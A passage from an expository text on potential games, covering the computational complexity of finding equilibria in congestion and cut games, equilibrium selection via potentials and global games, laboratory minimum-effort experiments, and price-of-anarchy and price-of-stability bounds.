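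The game is a variant of the spiral, with an extra row and column of negative payoffs that steer players to the spiral's start when they begin with equal probabilities. Even with the softer choice, players are slow to discover the higher payoffs. If a strategy is behind by a total of g, its probability is at most a constant divided by ηg. In the spiral, g grows in proportion to the number of rounds t, while η falls more slowly than 1/t, so the probability of the strategies further along the path stays close to zero.

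Gradient steps on the probabilities avoid this problem because they start from the current probabilities. Once a bad strategy's probability reaches zero, it doesn't matter how much payoff the strategy would have lost in the past. Its probability can start rising as soon as the strategy becomes the better one.

No-regret rules also have an upper bound on how long they take if the players update in turn and are lazy, meaning they change their probabilities only when this raises their current payoff by at least ε. The players then reach a 2ε-equilibrium within exp(O(1/ε²)) rounds, where O(1/ε²) means at most a constant times 1/ε². Each change raises the potential by at least ε, which limits the number of changes. If a player could gain more than ε but didn't change, regret would build up until the rule made them change. The total time elapsed at each change is at most about 1 + C/ε times the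 total at the previous one, for some constant C. So the waits can grow exponentially, as they do in the spiral, but only up to a limit.

### Dividing a network into two camps

The spiral is hard only for certain learning rules. Anyone who can see the payoff table could find the 7 at a glance. With 100 players, the table would have about 10³⁰ profiles, too many to scan, but we can often describe such a game briefly by listing its roads or links. We can then ask whether any method, including one run by a central computer, can find an equilibrium quickly.

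In one potential game, people in a network divide into two camps. Each link has a positive weight that measures how much the two people dislike each other, and each person's payoff is the total weight of their links to the other camp. When one person switches camps, their payoff and the total weight of all links between the camps change by the same amount. This total, called the weight of the cut, is therefore an exact potential. The game is an Ising model without fields, in which the coupling for each link is minus half its weight.

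A pure equilibrium is a locally best cut, meaning one that no single person can improve by switching camps. It may be far from the best cut. Suppose four people are arranged in a square and dislike their neighbours equally. If opposite corners share a camp, all four links run between the camps. If each camp is instead a pair of neighbours, only two links do, yet nobody gains by switching, because each person would exchange one disliked neighbour for another.

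With equal weights, people who take turns improving their positions can make at most as many moves as there are links. But weights can differ enormously. Writing 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 31 digits, so a game with a short description could allow an exponential number of small improvements.

The search for a local optimum of this kind belongs to a class of problems called PLS, short for polynomial local search. For such a problem, a computer can quickly find a starting solution, calculate the value of any solution, and either find a better neighbouring solution or confirm that none exists. The task is to find any solution with no better neighbour. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PLS. "Fast" here means that the time grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description.

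*Computational Complexity of Hedonic Games on Sparse Graphs* (2019) notes that finding a locally best cut is PLS-complete even if nobody has more than five links. The paper proves a similar result for people who can form any number of groups and have up to seven links each.

### Pure equilibria of congestion games

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. The game of two camps shows why, because it can be written as a congestion game. Each link of weight w becomes two resources, one for each camp. A resource has zero cost if one person uses it and a cost of w per person if two do. A person who joins a camp uses that camp's resource for each of their links, so their cost is the total weight of their links to disliked neighbours in that camp. A fast way to find equilibria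 of congestion games would therefore also find locally best cuts.

(Their own proof uses groups of three instead of pairs, with a cost when all three members make the same choice.)

The result still holds if every player can choose from the same sets of resources, or if the resources are roads and each driver has their own start and destination. In all these cases, some games have a starting profile from which every improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long, no matter which player moves at each step.

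Finding an equilibrium that players can reach from a given starting profile through improving moves is even harder. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Mixed equilibria

Finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, might be easier than finding a pure one, since every pure equilibrium is still an equilibrium when players can randomise. The problem of finding either kind is in PLS and also in PPAD, a class that includes finding equilibria of general games and the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. In PPAD's defining problem, you are given one end of a line in an enormous network and have to find another end of a line. One must exist, but following the line step by step may take exponentially long.

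Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class CLS (continuous local search) to describe problems that belong to both PLS and PPAD. In these problems, the goal is to find a point where a continuous improvement process stops. They expected CLS to be smaller than the overlap between PLS and PPAD. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) proved that CLS is the whole overlap, and that it consists of exactly the problems that gradient descent can solve on a bounded region, given enough time.

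A CLS-complete problem is therefore probably hard. If we had a fast method for one, we could take any problem in PLS and any problem in PPAD and quickly solve at least one of them, though we could not choose which. Some cryptographic assumptions also imply that CLS contains hard problems.

*Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) proved that finding an equilibrium of a congestion game, pure or mixed, is CLS-complete. The proof uses a game whose equilibria reveal where gradient steps on a given function would stop. This is difficult because players who randomise may not represent any single point. In the basic version, one team chooses a point x and another chooses a point y. Every player's payoff falls by the squared distance between x and y and rises slightly with the function's value at x. Each team's best reply is close to the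 average of the other team's choices, so both teams concentrate their choices in a small area and then have an incentive to move towards higher values of the function.

The final version needs payoffs that depend on five players at a time, and its resources don't form a road network. In September 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved that the problem remains CLS-complete in two much simpler kinds of game:

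- network congestion games in which the cost of each road is proportional to the number of drivers on it
- network coordination games in which each player has two strategies and both players on a link receive the same payoff from it.

The second kind consists of Ising models whose fields and couplings can have either sign. So even an Ising game, whose potential has only single and pair terms, can have an equilibrium that is hard to find.

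The proof starts from another CLS-complete problem, finding a point where gradient descent would stop on a quadratic function such as (z − ½)². This function contains z², but the potential of a coordination game can't contain the square of a player's probability. Using two players with probabilities x and y as copies of z, and replacing z² with xy, can give the wrong answer. In this example, the cost becomes (x − ½)(y − ½), which is lowest when one player chooses 0 and the other chooses 1, although the right answer is ½ for both.

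Adding terms that make the copies agree isn't enough, because a coordination game always has a pure equilibrium, while the original function may have no solution made up only of zeros and ones. The construction therefore adds control players, each with its own pair of copies of z, and decodes an equilibrium in one of two ways. If any control player randomises, its copies must agree, and we can read the solution directly from them. If all control players choose pure strategies, their choices form a locally best solution to a second problem, which searches for a low point of the same function on a fine grid. That solution also leads to an answer to the original problem.

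### What remains tractable

These results don't rule out finding an approximate equilibrium. Suppose 100 drivers play a congestion game in which delays never fall with use and no driver's delay can exceed 1. Rosenthal's sum is then at most 100, so if drivers move only when they reduce their own delay by more than 0.01, they stop after fewer than 10,000 moves. Similarly, gradient steps can reach a point where they almost stop, to within a tolerance ε, in time polynomial in 1/ε. The hard cases require exponential precision. If the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε², each further correct digit multiplies it by 100.

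How we measure the approximation matters. In the example, a driver whose total cost is only 0.01 would not bother to move, even if moving would halve it. We could instead require that no player can cut their own cost by more than some factor. Skopalik and Vöcking proved in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* that finding such a profile is PLS-complete for general congestion games, even if the factor is large.

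Some games are easy to solve because of their structure. If all drivers share the same start and destination and costs never fall with use, Fabrikant and colleagues find a pure equilibrium by turning the game into the standard problem of sending a flow through a network at minimum cost. They replace each road with n copies that each carry at most one driver, where the first copy costs c(1), the second c(2), and so on. In our game with three drivers, the copies of road A cost 2, 4 and 6, and the copies of road B cost 4, 5 and 6. The three lowest costs add up to 2 + 4 + 4 = 10, the minimum of R. Games with a very large number of drivers who each have little effect on traffic are also easy to solve, because minimising R is a convex problem if costs rise with traffic.

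Small random changes to the payoffs can also make long improvement paths unlikely. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) considers the game of two camps, with each weight drawn independently from its own distribution between 0 and 1. The distributions can differ, but none can have a density above φ. If there are n players and m links, and nobody has more than Δ links, the expected number of best replies before the players reach an equilibrium is at most proportional to

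2^Δ × n × m² × φ.

A simple estimate helps explain this bound. A path can be very long only if it includes very small gains. For a given player and a given arrangement of their neighbours, the chance that switching yields a positive gain below δ is at most φδ. Each player's neighbours have at most 2^Δ arrangements, so there are at most n × 2^Δ cases. The smallest gain is therefore unlikely to be much below 1/(n × 2^Δ × φ), and the weight of the cut never exceeds m.

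For 100 players with five links each and weights random within a range of 0.01, the formula gives a bound of about 2 × 10¹⁰. This is probably far more than the players would need, but it is still tiny compared with the number of profiles, about 10³⁰. If no player has more than five links, the bound grows only polynomially with the number of players, although finding an equilibrium for the worst possible weights is still PLS-complete. With 20 links each, the factor 2^Δ alone is about a million.

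## Which equilibrium to expect: theory and laboratory tests

An exact potential ranks the equilibria of a game, so we could predict that players will end up at the potential maximiser. Log-linear learning gives one reason to believe this prediction, but only if players make a particular kind of mistake. Other arguments rely on what players know about one another's payoffs, and several experiments have tested the prediction directly. In some games, though, the prediction doesn't narrow down the equilibria, because all of them maximise the potential.

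### When every equilibrium is a maximiser

Suppose players choose numbers from intervals and P is smooth and concave, like a single rounded hill. At an equilibrium, no player can raise P by changing only their own number. Because P is smooth and concave, changing several players' numbers at once cannot raise it either, so every equilibrium is a potential maximiser.

Abraham Neyman proved a stronger result in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997). In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator, such as a traffic light, draws a profile at random and privately tells each player their part in it, and nobody gains by deviating from it. If payoffs are bounded and the potential is smooth and concave, every correlated equilibrium puts all its probability on potential maximisers. If the potential is also strictly concave and the strategy sets are compact, there is only one correlated equilibrium.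 This is true of the oligopoly with linear demand if each firm has limited capacity and smooth, convex costs.

Smoothness matters, because players can get stuck at a kink, as we saw with the two people who above all want to stay together.

Concavity is also not enough if players can choose only whole numbers. Ui (2004), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, gives the example of two players who both receive

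v = −x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂ + x₁/3 + x₂/2.

If the two players can choose any numbers from 0 to 1, the only equilibrium is (7/18, 4/9). If they can choose only 0 or 1, the potential v is 0 at (0, 0), −1/6 at (1, 1), and −1/2 or less at the other two profiles. Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are then equilibria, but only (0, 0) maximises v.

Ui's remedy is a condition called the larger midpoint property. It applies to any two profiles that are two steps apart, where a step changes one player's number by 1. Some profile one step from both must have a potential above the lower of theirs, or at least equal to theirs if the two have the same potential. This rules out dips like the one between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

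If the property holds, every equilibrium maximises P. When we walk from an equilibrium to any other profile, taking the best available step each time, the first step can't raise P. A later rise would mean that the walk had passed through a dip, which the property rules out, so P never rises along the way. The property isn't necessary for this result. In the game with three drivers and two roads, all three equilibria have the lowest possible R, 10, but the property fails because the profiles between them have an R of 11 or 12.

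### A stag hunt where the criteria disagree

Coordination games usually have several equilibria with different potentials. Suppose a hare is worth 2 and a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 (P = 1) | 0, 2 (P = 0) |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 (P = 0) | 2, 2 (P = 2) |

Both hunters prefer (Stag, Stag), but the potential is highest at (Hare, Hare).

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing among equilibria. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that every player prefers, which here is (Stag, Stag). In a 2×2 game, risk dominance favours the equilibrium where the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger. Each hunter would lose 1 by leaving (Stag, Stag) and 2 by leaving (Hare, Hare). The products are 1 and 4, so (Hare, Hare) is risk dominant. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff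 dominance.

In a 2×2 game with an exact potential and two such equilibria, risk dominance always agrees with the potential. Let L₁ and L₂ be the players' losses from leaving one equilibrium, and M₁ and M₂ their losses from leaving the other. The test on a loop of four profiles requires L₁ + M₁ = L₂ + M₂. If we call this total K, then

L₁L₂ − M₁M₂ = K(L₁ − M₂),

and L₁ − M₂ is the difference in potential between the two equilibria. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 would multiply both products by 3, so it can't change which equilibrium is risk dominant. It can change which one log-linear learning selects, as we saw in the game with two spins.

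### Small doubts about payoffs

The hunters know each other's payoffs exactly, and each knows that the other knows. A small departure from this assumption can eliminate (Stag, Stag).

Suppose that, with a small probability ε, hunter 1's spear is broken, in which case hunter 1 must choose Hare. If the spear is intact, hunter 1's phone automatically sends hunter 2 a message to confirm it. Hunter 2's phone acknowledges the message, hunter 1's phone acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Each message fails to arrive with probability ε, which ends the exchange. (Ariel Rubinstein made this kind of example famous.)

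If hunter 2 receives no message, either the spear is broken, which has probability ε, or the first message failed, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The first explanation is slightly more likely, so hunter 2 believes that hunter 1 will choose Hare with probability above 1/2. Stag is the best reply only if the other hunter chooses it with probability at least 2/3, so hunter 2 chooses Hare.

Now suppose the spear is intact but hunter 1 receives no acknowledgement. Hunter 1's message is slightly more likely to have failed than hunter 2's reply, and if the message failed, hunter 2 will choose Hare. Hunter 1 therefore chooses Hare too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so neither hunter ever chooses Stag, however small ε is.

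Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris call an equilibrium robust if every game with sufficiently small doubts of this kind has an equilibrium in which the players almost always play the original one. Ui proved that if a finite game has an exact potential with a single maximiser, that maximiser is robust. The doubts can involve any number of messages or private signals, however correlated. But with probability 1 − ε, all players must have their original payoffs and know their own. Any player with different payoffs must have a strictly dominant strategy, as the hunter with the broken spear does.

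A set of rules tells each player what to do for every signal they might receive. Among the sets in which the committed players follow their dominant strategies, the proof uses one that maximizes the expected value of P. Players with their original payoffs cannot gain by deviating from it, because any gain would raise the expected value of P by the same amount, and that value is already as high as possible. The committed players cannot gain either, since their strategies are dominant, so the rules are an equilibrium.

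If all the ordinary players chose their parts in the potential maximiser, the expected value of P would be at least (1 − ε)P_max + εP_min. If the players end up at the maximiser with probability q, it is at most qP_max + (1 − q)P_next, where P_next is the second-highest value. Combining the two gives

q ≥ 1 − ε × (P_max − P_min)/(P_max − P_next).

In the stag hunt, this guarantee is 1 − 2ε, so a 1% doubt leaves an equilibrium in which both hunters choose Hare at least 98% of the time. If a hare were worth only 1.6, the two equilibria would have potentials of 1.6 and 1.4, and the guarantee would fall to 92%.

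The theorem guarantees that one equilibrium of the perturbed game is close to the maximiser, but the perturbed game may have others. It also leaves open whether another equilibrium of the original game is robust. Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel (2019), in *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium*, asked when all equilibria of the perturbed games must be close to the original one. Under some continuity conditions, this happens only if the original equilibrium is the game's unique correlated equilibrium. Neyman's strictly concave potentials therefore support a much firmer prediction than a potential that merely has a single highest point.

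### Robustness without an exact potential

Kajii and Morris had already found another condition for robustness. Suppose player i's part in an equilibrium is a best reply whenever i thinks the others will play their parts with probability at least pᵢ. If these thresholds add up to less than 1, the equilibrium is robust. At (Hare, Hare), each threshold is 1/3, so the condition holds. Oyama's lecture slides *Global Games* (2024) show that this condition is the same as risk dominance in 2×2 coordination games.

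In larger games, a test based on the thresholds can fail to identify a potential maximiser. Ui presents a 3×3 game in which both players always receive the same payoff, and the best of its three pure equilibria gives each player 4. Playing this equilibrium is guaranteed to be a best reply only if each player is at least 60% sure that the other will play it too. The thresholds therefore add up to at least 1.2, but the equilibrium is still robust because it is the only potential maximiser.

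Morris and Ui (2002), in *Generalized Potentials and Robust Sets of Equilibria*, brought both conditions under one theorem by assigning values to sets of profiles instead of single profiles. Their example is a game where neither condition applies:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four profiles in the upper left form a cycle, as in matching pennies, so no exact potential exists. But a player who thinks the other has at least a 1/3 chance of choosing A or B always has a best reply among A and B. We can therefore treat "A or B" as a single choice. A generalised potential assigns 2 to this block of four profiles, 1 to the whole table, and 0 to the combinations in which only one player is restricted to A or B.

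Morris and Ui prove that the set of correlated equilibria within the highest-valued block is robust. In this game, their result supports predicting that the players will each choose A or B, even though (C, C) is the only pure equilibrium, but it doesn't identify which of the four profiles to expect. Oyama and Tercieux extend one version of the method by applying it repeatedly, each time discarding strategies outside the selected set.

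### Global games

Robustness allows very general doubts about payoffs but guarantees only that some equilibrium stays close to the original. Global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, restrict those doubts, which yields a unique prediction.

Let θ be the value of a hare, and suppose each hunter observes θ with a small independent error. The shared stag is still worth 3 to each hunter. If θ is above 3, Hare is best whatever the other hunter does, and if θ is below 0, Stag is.

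A hunter who observes a value just below 3 thinks there is about a 50% chance that the other observed a higher value and will choose Hare. Stag is then worth at most about 1.5, so this hunter chooses Hare too. Knowing this, hunters with slightly lower observations also choose Hare, and so on down. Hunters who observe values below 0 choose Stag, and the same reasoning extends this range upwards. If the errors are small and θ could be anywhere in a wide range, the two ranges meet near 1.5, where a hunter who expects the other to choose Stag half the time is indifferent between Stag and Hare.

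The potential is 3 − θ at (Stag, Stag) and θ at (Hare, Hare), and these are also equal at θ = 1.5. When a hare is worth 2, the hunters choose Hare.

With n identical players and two strategies, someone exactly at the dividing line considers every number of others above it, from 0 to n − 1, equally likely. Yildiz calls this the Laplacian belief. Let v(k) be the gain from choosing strategy 1 instead of 0 when k players choose 1, including oneself. The average gain under the Laplacian belief is

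[v(1) + v(2) + ⋯ + v(n)]/n,

and the sum in brackets is the potential when everyone chooses 1 minus the potential when nobody does. If v rises with k, the potential maximiser is therefore the profile in which everyone chooses the best reply to this belief.

*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extended the argument to any number of players and strategies. The paper assumes that higher strategies become more attractive both when others choose higher ones and when θ rises, that payoffs are continuous in θ, and that the highest or lowest strategy is dominant at extreme values of θ. As the errors shrink, only one strategy profile survives for almost every value of θ.

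Which profile survives can depend on how the errors are distributed. Oyama reproduces a table showing that this can happen with three non-identical players who have two strategies each, or with two identical players who have four each. It can't happen if the game has a suitable potential. Yildiz states that if the global game has an exact potential at every θ, the surviving profile maximises that potential wherever each player's payoff has a single peak in their own strategy.

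### The minimum-effort game

The minimum-effort game is a stag hunt with more players and more than two levels of effort. Player i chooses an effort eᵢ and receives

a × min(e) − b × eᵢ + c,

where min(e) is the lowest effort in the group and a is greater than b. If everyone chooses the same effort, a player who works harder pays b for nothing, and a player who works less loses a to save b. So every common effort level is an equilibrium, and everyone prefers the highest.

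The potential is a × min(e) minus b times the sum of all efforts. With n players at a common effort e, this equals (a − nb)e, which is highest at the lowest effort if a < nb and at the highest effort if a > nb. When there are two effort levels, the Laplacian belief gives the same threshold. A player who considers every number of hard workers among the others equally likely thinks there is a 1/n chance that all of them will work hard, so one more unit of effort changes the player's expected payoff by a/n − b.

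*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes an experiment on this game that John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990. Students at Texas A&M University chose efforts from 1 to 7 and learned the group minimum after each round. With a = $0.20, b = $0.10 and c = $0.60, each student earned $1.30 per round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1.

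| Group | b | Highest potential | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 people | $0.10 | Everyone at 1 | Began with widely varying efforts, and 72% reached 1 within 10 rounds |
| Same people | $0 | Everyone at 7 | 84% began at 7, and 96% reached it by round 5 |
| Same people | $0.10 | Everyone at 1 | 84% reached 1 within 5 rounds |
| Pairs, new partner each round | $0.10 | Any common effort | Efforts drifted with no clear trend |
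| Pairs, same partner | $0.10 | Any common effort | 90% reached 7 within 7 rounds |

Monderer and Shapley noticed in 1996 that the potential maximiser predicts what the large groups did. They offered no explanation and warned that the fit might be a coincidence.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. With b = 0, choosing 7 can never lower a player's payoff, so we don't need a potential to predict it. With b = $0.10, nb was at least seven times a, far from the threshold. The pairs were exactly at the threshold, where the potential is the same at every common effort. Players with a fixed partner could also hope to influence that partner's later choices, which an analysis of single rounds leaves out.

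Crawford attributes the large groups' behaviour to learning. If even one person chooses a low effort, the minimum falls, and everyone else does better by lowering their effort to match. This argument works for any b between 0 and a, so an experiment that varies only the cost of effort can distinguish this explanation from potential maximisation.

### Changing the cost of effort

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, ran such an experiment at the University of Virginia. Sixty students played in six sessions of ten, with a new random partner in each of ten rounds. In each round, a student chose an effort from 110 to 170 and received, in cents, the lower of the pair's two efforts minus c times their own. Here c is the cost of effort and a is 1, so the threshold is nc = 1.

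Efforts began near the middle in every session and then diverged depending on c. Over the last three rounds, the three sessions with c = 0.25 averaged 151, 166 and 159, and the three with c = 0.75 averaged 131, 112 and 135. Theories based only on best replies can't account for the difference, because at both values of c the best reply is to match the partner's effort.

The direction fits the potential, but the averages of 159 and 126 are well short of its maximisers, 170 and 110. More time didn't seem to help, since two further sessions of 20 rounds showed no drift towards the limits after about round 7. Goeree and Holt therefore add noise. Their stochastic potential is

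expected potential + μ × entropy,

where entropy measures how widely the players spread their choices. The parameter μ corresponds to 1/β in log-linear learning. They estimated μ = 7.4 from the last three rounds of these sessions, which gives predicted averages of 154 and 126.

A stricter test is whether the same μ predicts behaviour in other games. Goeree and Holt used it for groups of three, with one session at each cost. With c = 0.5 (nc = 1.5), efforts fell and ended close to the predicted 129. With c = 0.1 (nc = 0.3), efforts rose as expected but overshot the predicted 154 and stayed at the upper limit from round 7.

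The concept was harder to apply when the group's output depended on the median effort. With three players and c = 0.4, the potential is highest when two players choose 170 and one chooses 110. Randomly matched strangers have no way to decide who should choose 110, so Goeree and Holt assumed that all players draw their efforts from the same distribution.

| Cost of effort | Predicted average, using μ = 7.4 | Observed average |
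|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 (two sessions) |
| 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The order is right, but the predicted differences are too small. Outcomes also depend on history, which predictions based only on payoffs cannot capture. Goeree and Holt suggest that the high-cost session that ended at 112 did so because early low efforts made its participants pessimistic. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had earlier run a median game with larger groups and a penalty for being far from the median, and every group's final outcome depended on its median in the first round.

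Relationships between players can also change the outcome. Chen and Chen, in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, chose costs at which people without a shared group identity end up choosing low effort. When they made a shared identity salient, people playing with members of their own group learned to choose high effort.

A potential can accommodate this if people care about each other's earnings. Suppose each of two players puts weight α on their partner's earnings and 1 − α on their own. The partner's cost of effort is outside a player's control, so it drops out of the potential, which becomes

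min(e) − (1 − α)c × (e₁ + e₂).

With c = 0.75, the maximiser switches from the lowest to the highest effort once α exceeds 1/3. But an experimenter who chooses α after seeing the results could explain either outcome, so a test needs a separate measure of how much participants care about each other.

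## Whether maximising the potential serves the players

Even if players reach the potential maximiser, they may not like it. In the 1996 prisoner's dilemma, P is highest when both players defect, although each then gets 1 instead of the 6 they would get if both cooperated. The two steps from mutual cooperation to mutual defection show what P leaves out:

| Step | Mover's gain (change in P) | Other player's gain | Change in welfare |
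|---|---|---|---|
| First player defects | +3 | −6 | −3 |
| Second player defects | +1 | −8 | −7 |

Welfare is the sum of the payoffs, so when one player switches,

change in welfare = change in P + change in the other players' payoffs.

P rises by 4 over the two steps while welfare falls by 10, because each defector gains less than the other player loses.

P alone can't show whether such losses occur. Suppose each player gets an extra 10 whenever the other defects. A player's own choice doesn't affect their bonus, so P stays the same. But mutual defection now gives each player 11, while mutual cooperation still gives each 6, so both players are best off at the maximiser.

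### Moloch games

*Moloch games*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that P describes what a group's dynamics "want" rather than what would be good for its members. It calls potential games "Moloch games" and P the Moloch's utility function, after Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about traps in which competition leaves everyone worse off. In the post's prisoner's dilemma, P is −3 if both players cooperate, −1 if one defects and 0 if both defect. P is therefore highest at mutual defection, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

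The post extends the idea to games without a potential. If two profiles differ in only one player's strategy, the Moloch prefers the one that player prefers. In matching pennies, these preferences form a cycle. The post concludes that a game has an ordinal potential whenever the preferences are transitive. More precisely, Voorneveld and Norde found that a finite game has an ordinal potential exactly when it has no weak improvement cycle.

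Readers raised several objections in the comments. One was to the post's remark that players behave like a Moloch that controls all of them at once. Such a controller could move straight to the highest value of P, but players who switch one at a time can get stuck at a lower peak, as the hunters do at (Hare, Hare) when a stag is worth 3. The post says that equilibria correspond to local optima, so the objection applies to its wording, not to the definition.

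Another reader thought that a Moloch should lead to an outcome nobody is happy with. The definition doesn't require this, and the post's example would still qualify if mutual defection gave each player a payoff of 5. The reply was that one should first ask what a group's dynamics lead to, and then how far this is from what is good for its members. That order is reasonable, but P doesn't contain enough information to answer the second question.

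A third objection was that Moloch is only the result of agents with conflicting goals, so treating it as an agent adds nothing. In a related exchange, a defender of the idea agreed that economists already understand how individual choices can produce bad outcomes, but said the idea adds a view of the whole system as optimising in some direction. An exact potential supports this view, since it ranks all profiles and can help predict which equilibrium players reach. But we can make these predictions from P and a model of how players choose, without imagining an agent. If the game has only an ordinal potential, we also may not be able to say which of two equilibria the group "wants", because different potentials for the same game can rank them differently.

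### Measuring the loss

Two ratios measure how much players lose by acting separately. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues explain that the price of stability suits situations where someone can propose a solution to all the players, who will follow it if nobody gains by leaving it.

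The economist Arthur Pigou gave a simple example with two roads. One always takes an hour. The other takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. At equilibrium, everyone takes the second road, because it is faster than the first until all the drivers are on it. The average journey then takes an hour.

If a fraction x takes the second road, the average is

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = x² − x + 1,

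which is lowest at x = ½, where it is ¾. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3. The price of stability is the same because there is only one equilibrium.

The drivers' choices instead minimise R = x²/2 + 1 − x, the integral version of Rosenthal's sum, which is lowest at x = 1. R differs from total travel time because it leaves out the delay that each driver causes others. At x = ½, a driver who moves to the second road saves half an hour but delays the drivers already there by half an hour in total. Beyond that point, each driver who moves saves less time than the others lose.

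New roads can make this worse. In Braess's example, which *CSE 6319 Notes 2* (2024) describes, drivers split evenly between two routes, each with one road that takes an hour and one whose delay in hours equals the fraction of drivers on it. Every journey takes 1.5 hours. A new road with no delay then lets drivers use both variable roads. Everyone does so, and every journey takes 2 hours. R falls from 1.25 to 1 while the average time rises by half an hour.

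Both examples have a ratio of 4/3, which Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows to be the worst possible for very many small drivers if every road has an affine cost c(x) = ax + b, with a and b not negative. One short proof compares the traffic x on each road at equilibrium with the traffic y under the best plan. At equilibrium every driver already has the fastest route at current delays, so the sum of x × c(x) over all roads is at most the sum of y × c(x). For each road,

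y × c(x) = y × c(y) + a × y(x − y) ≤ y × c(y) + ¼ × x × c(x),

because y(x − y) is never more than x²/4. Adding up the roads, the equilibrium cost is at most the best cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost, which gives 4/3.

Losses can be larger when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If Pigou's second road takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it at equilibrium, but the best plan puts about 79% of drivers there and reduces the average time from 1 hour to about 0.28 hours. The equilibrium average is therefore about 3.5 times the best possible average.

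### Sharing the cost of a network

In Anshelevich and colleagues' game, each of n players chooses links to connect certain places. Each link has a fixed cost, which its users split equally. The price of anarchy can be as high as n. For example, if two parallel links cost 1 and n and everyone uses the expensive one, each player pays 1 and would still pay 1 after switching alone to the cheap one.

The best equilibrium is much closer to the optimum. Let H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/m. A link with cost c and m users adds c to the total cost and c × H(m) to Rosenthal's sum, since its successive users would pay c, c/2, c/3 and so on. For any profile s,

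cost(s) ≤ R(s) ≤ H(n) × cost(s).

Now start at the cheapest profile s* and let players improve in turn until they reach an equilibrium s. Each move lowers R, so

cost(s) ≤ R(s) ≤ R(s*) ≤ H(n) × cost(s*).

The price of stability is therefore at most H(n), which is about 2.9 for 10 players and 5.2 for 100. This argument requires only that R stay within a known factor of welfare.

Anshelevich and colleagues also show that the bound is tight. Suppose four players can share a link that costs 1.01, or each use their own private link, with costs of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If they all share, each pays 0.2525, so the player with the cheapest private link leaves and pays 0.25. The other three now pay about 0.337 each, so the next player leaves and pays 1/3. The last two leave in the same way. Together they end up paying 25/12, about 2.08, because each player ignored how leaving would raise the others'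 shares.

The proof doesn't give a practical way to find a good equilibrium, since it starts from the lowest-cost profile and the improvement path can be exponentially long. Deciding whether there is an equilibrium below a given cost is NP-hard. If players instead pay in proportion to their weights, Rosenthal's sum no longer matches their incentives, and the price of stability can grow in proportion to n.

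### The 5/2 bound

In 2005, two groups of researchers found that the price of anarchy is 5/2 in congestion games with affine costs, where individual players are large enough to affect the traffic. Suppose x players use a resource at an equilibrium and y players use it at the best profile. If each player considered switching alone to their part in the best profile, they would find at most x + 1 users on the resource, counting themselves. Since nobody gains by switching, the equilibrium cost C is at most the sum of y × c(x + 1) over all resources. For whole numbers,

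y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x²,

so C is at most 5/3 of the best cost plus 1/3 of C. Rearranging gives 5/2.

This argument doesn't use the potential, and it also covers mixed and coarse correlated equilibria. The potential R gives a better bound for the best equilibrium. With affine costs, R lies between half the total cost and the total cost, so if players start at the profile with the lowest total cost and take turns reducing their own costs, they reach an equilibrium with at most twice that total cost.

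Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, argue that the standard examples that attain 5/2 rely on equilibria that learning players would leave. In one example, three players in a circle each own a resource u and a resource v, and the cost to each user of a resource equals the number of players using it. Each player can use either their own two resources or the next player's two and the remaining player's v.

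| Players using their own resources | R | Total cost | Saving if one more switches to their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | – |

The first row is an equilibrium with 15/6 = 5/2 times the lowest cost. But each player is indifferent there, and R is at its maximum. If there is any chance that another player uses their own resources, a player does strictly better by also using their own. Learning rules that steadily lower R therefore lead away from this equilibrium, unless the players start exactly there. In the other standard example, with four players, the bad equilibrium is a saddle point of R and also repels almost all learning paths.

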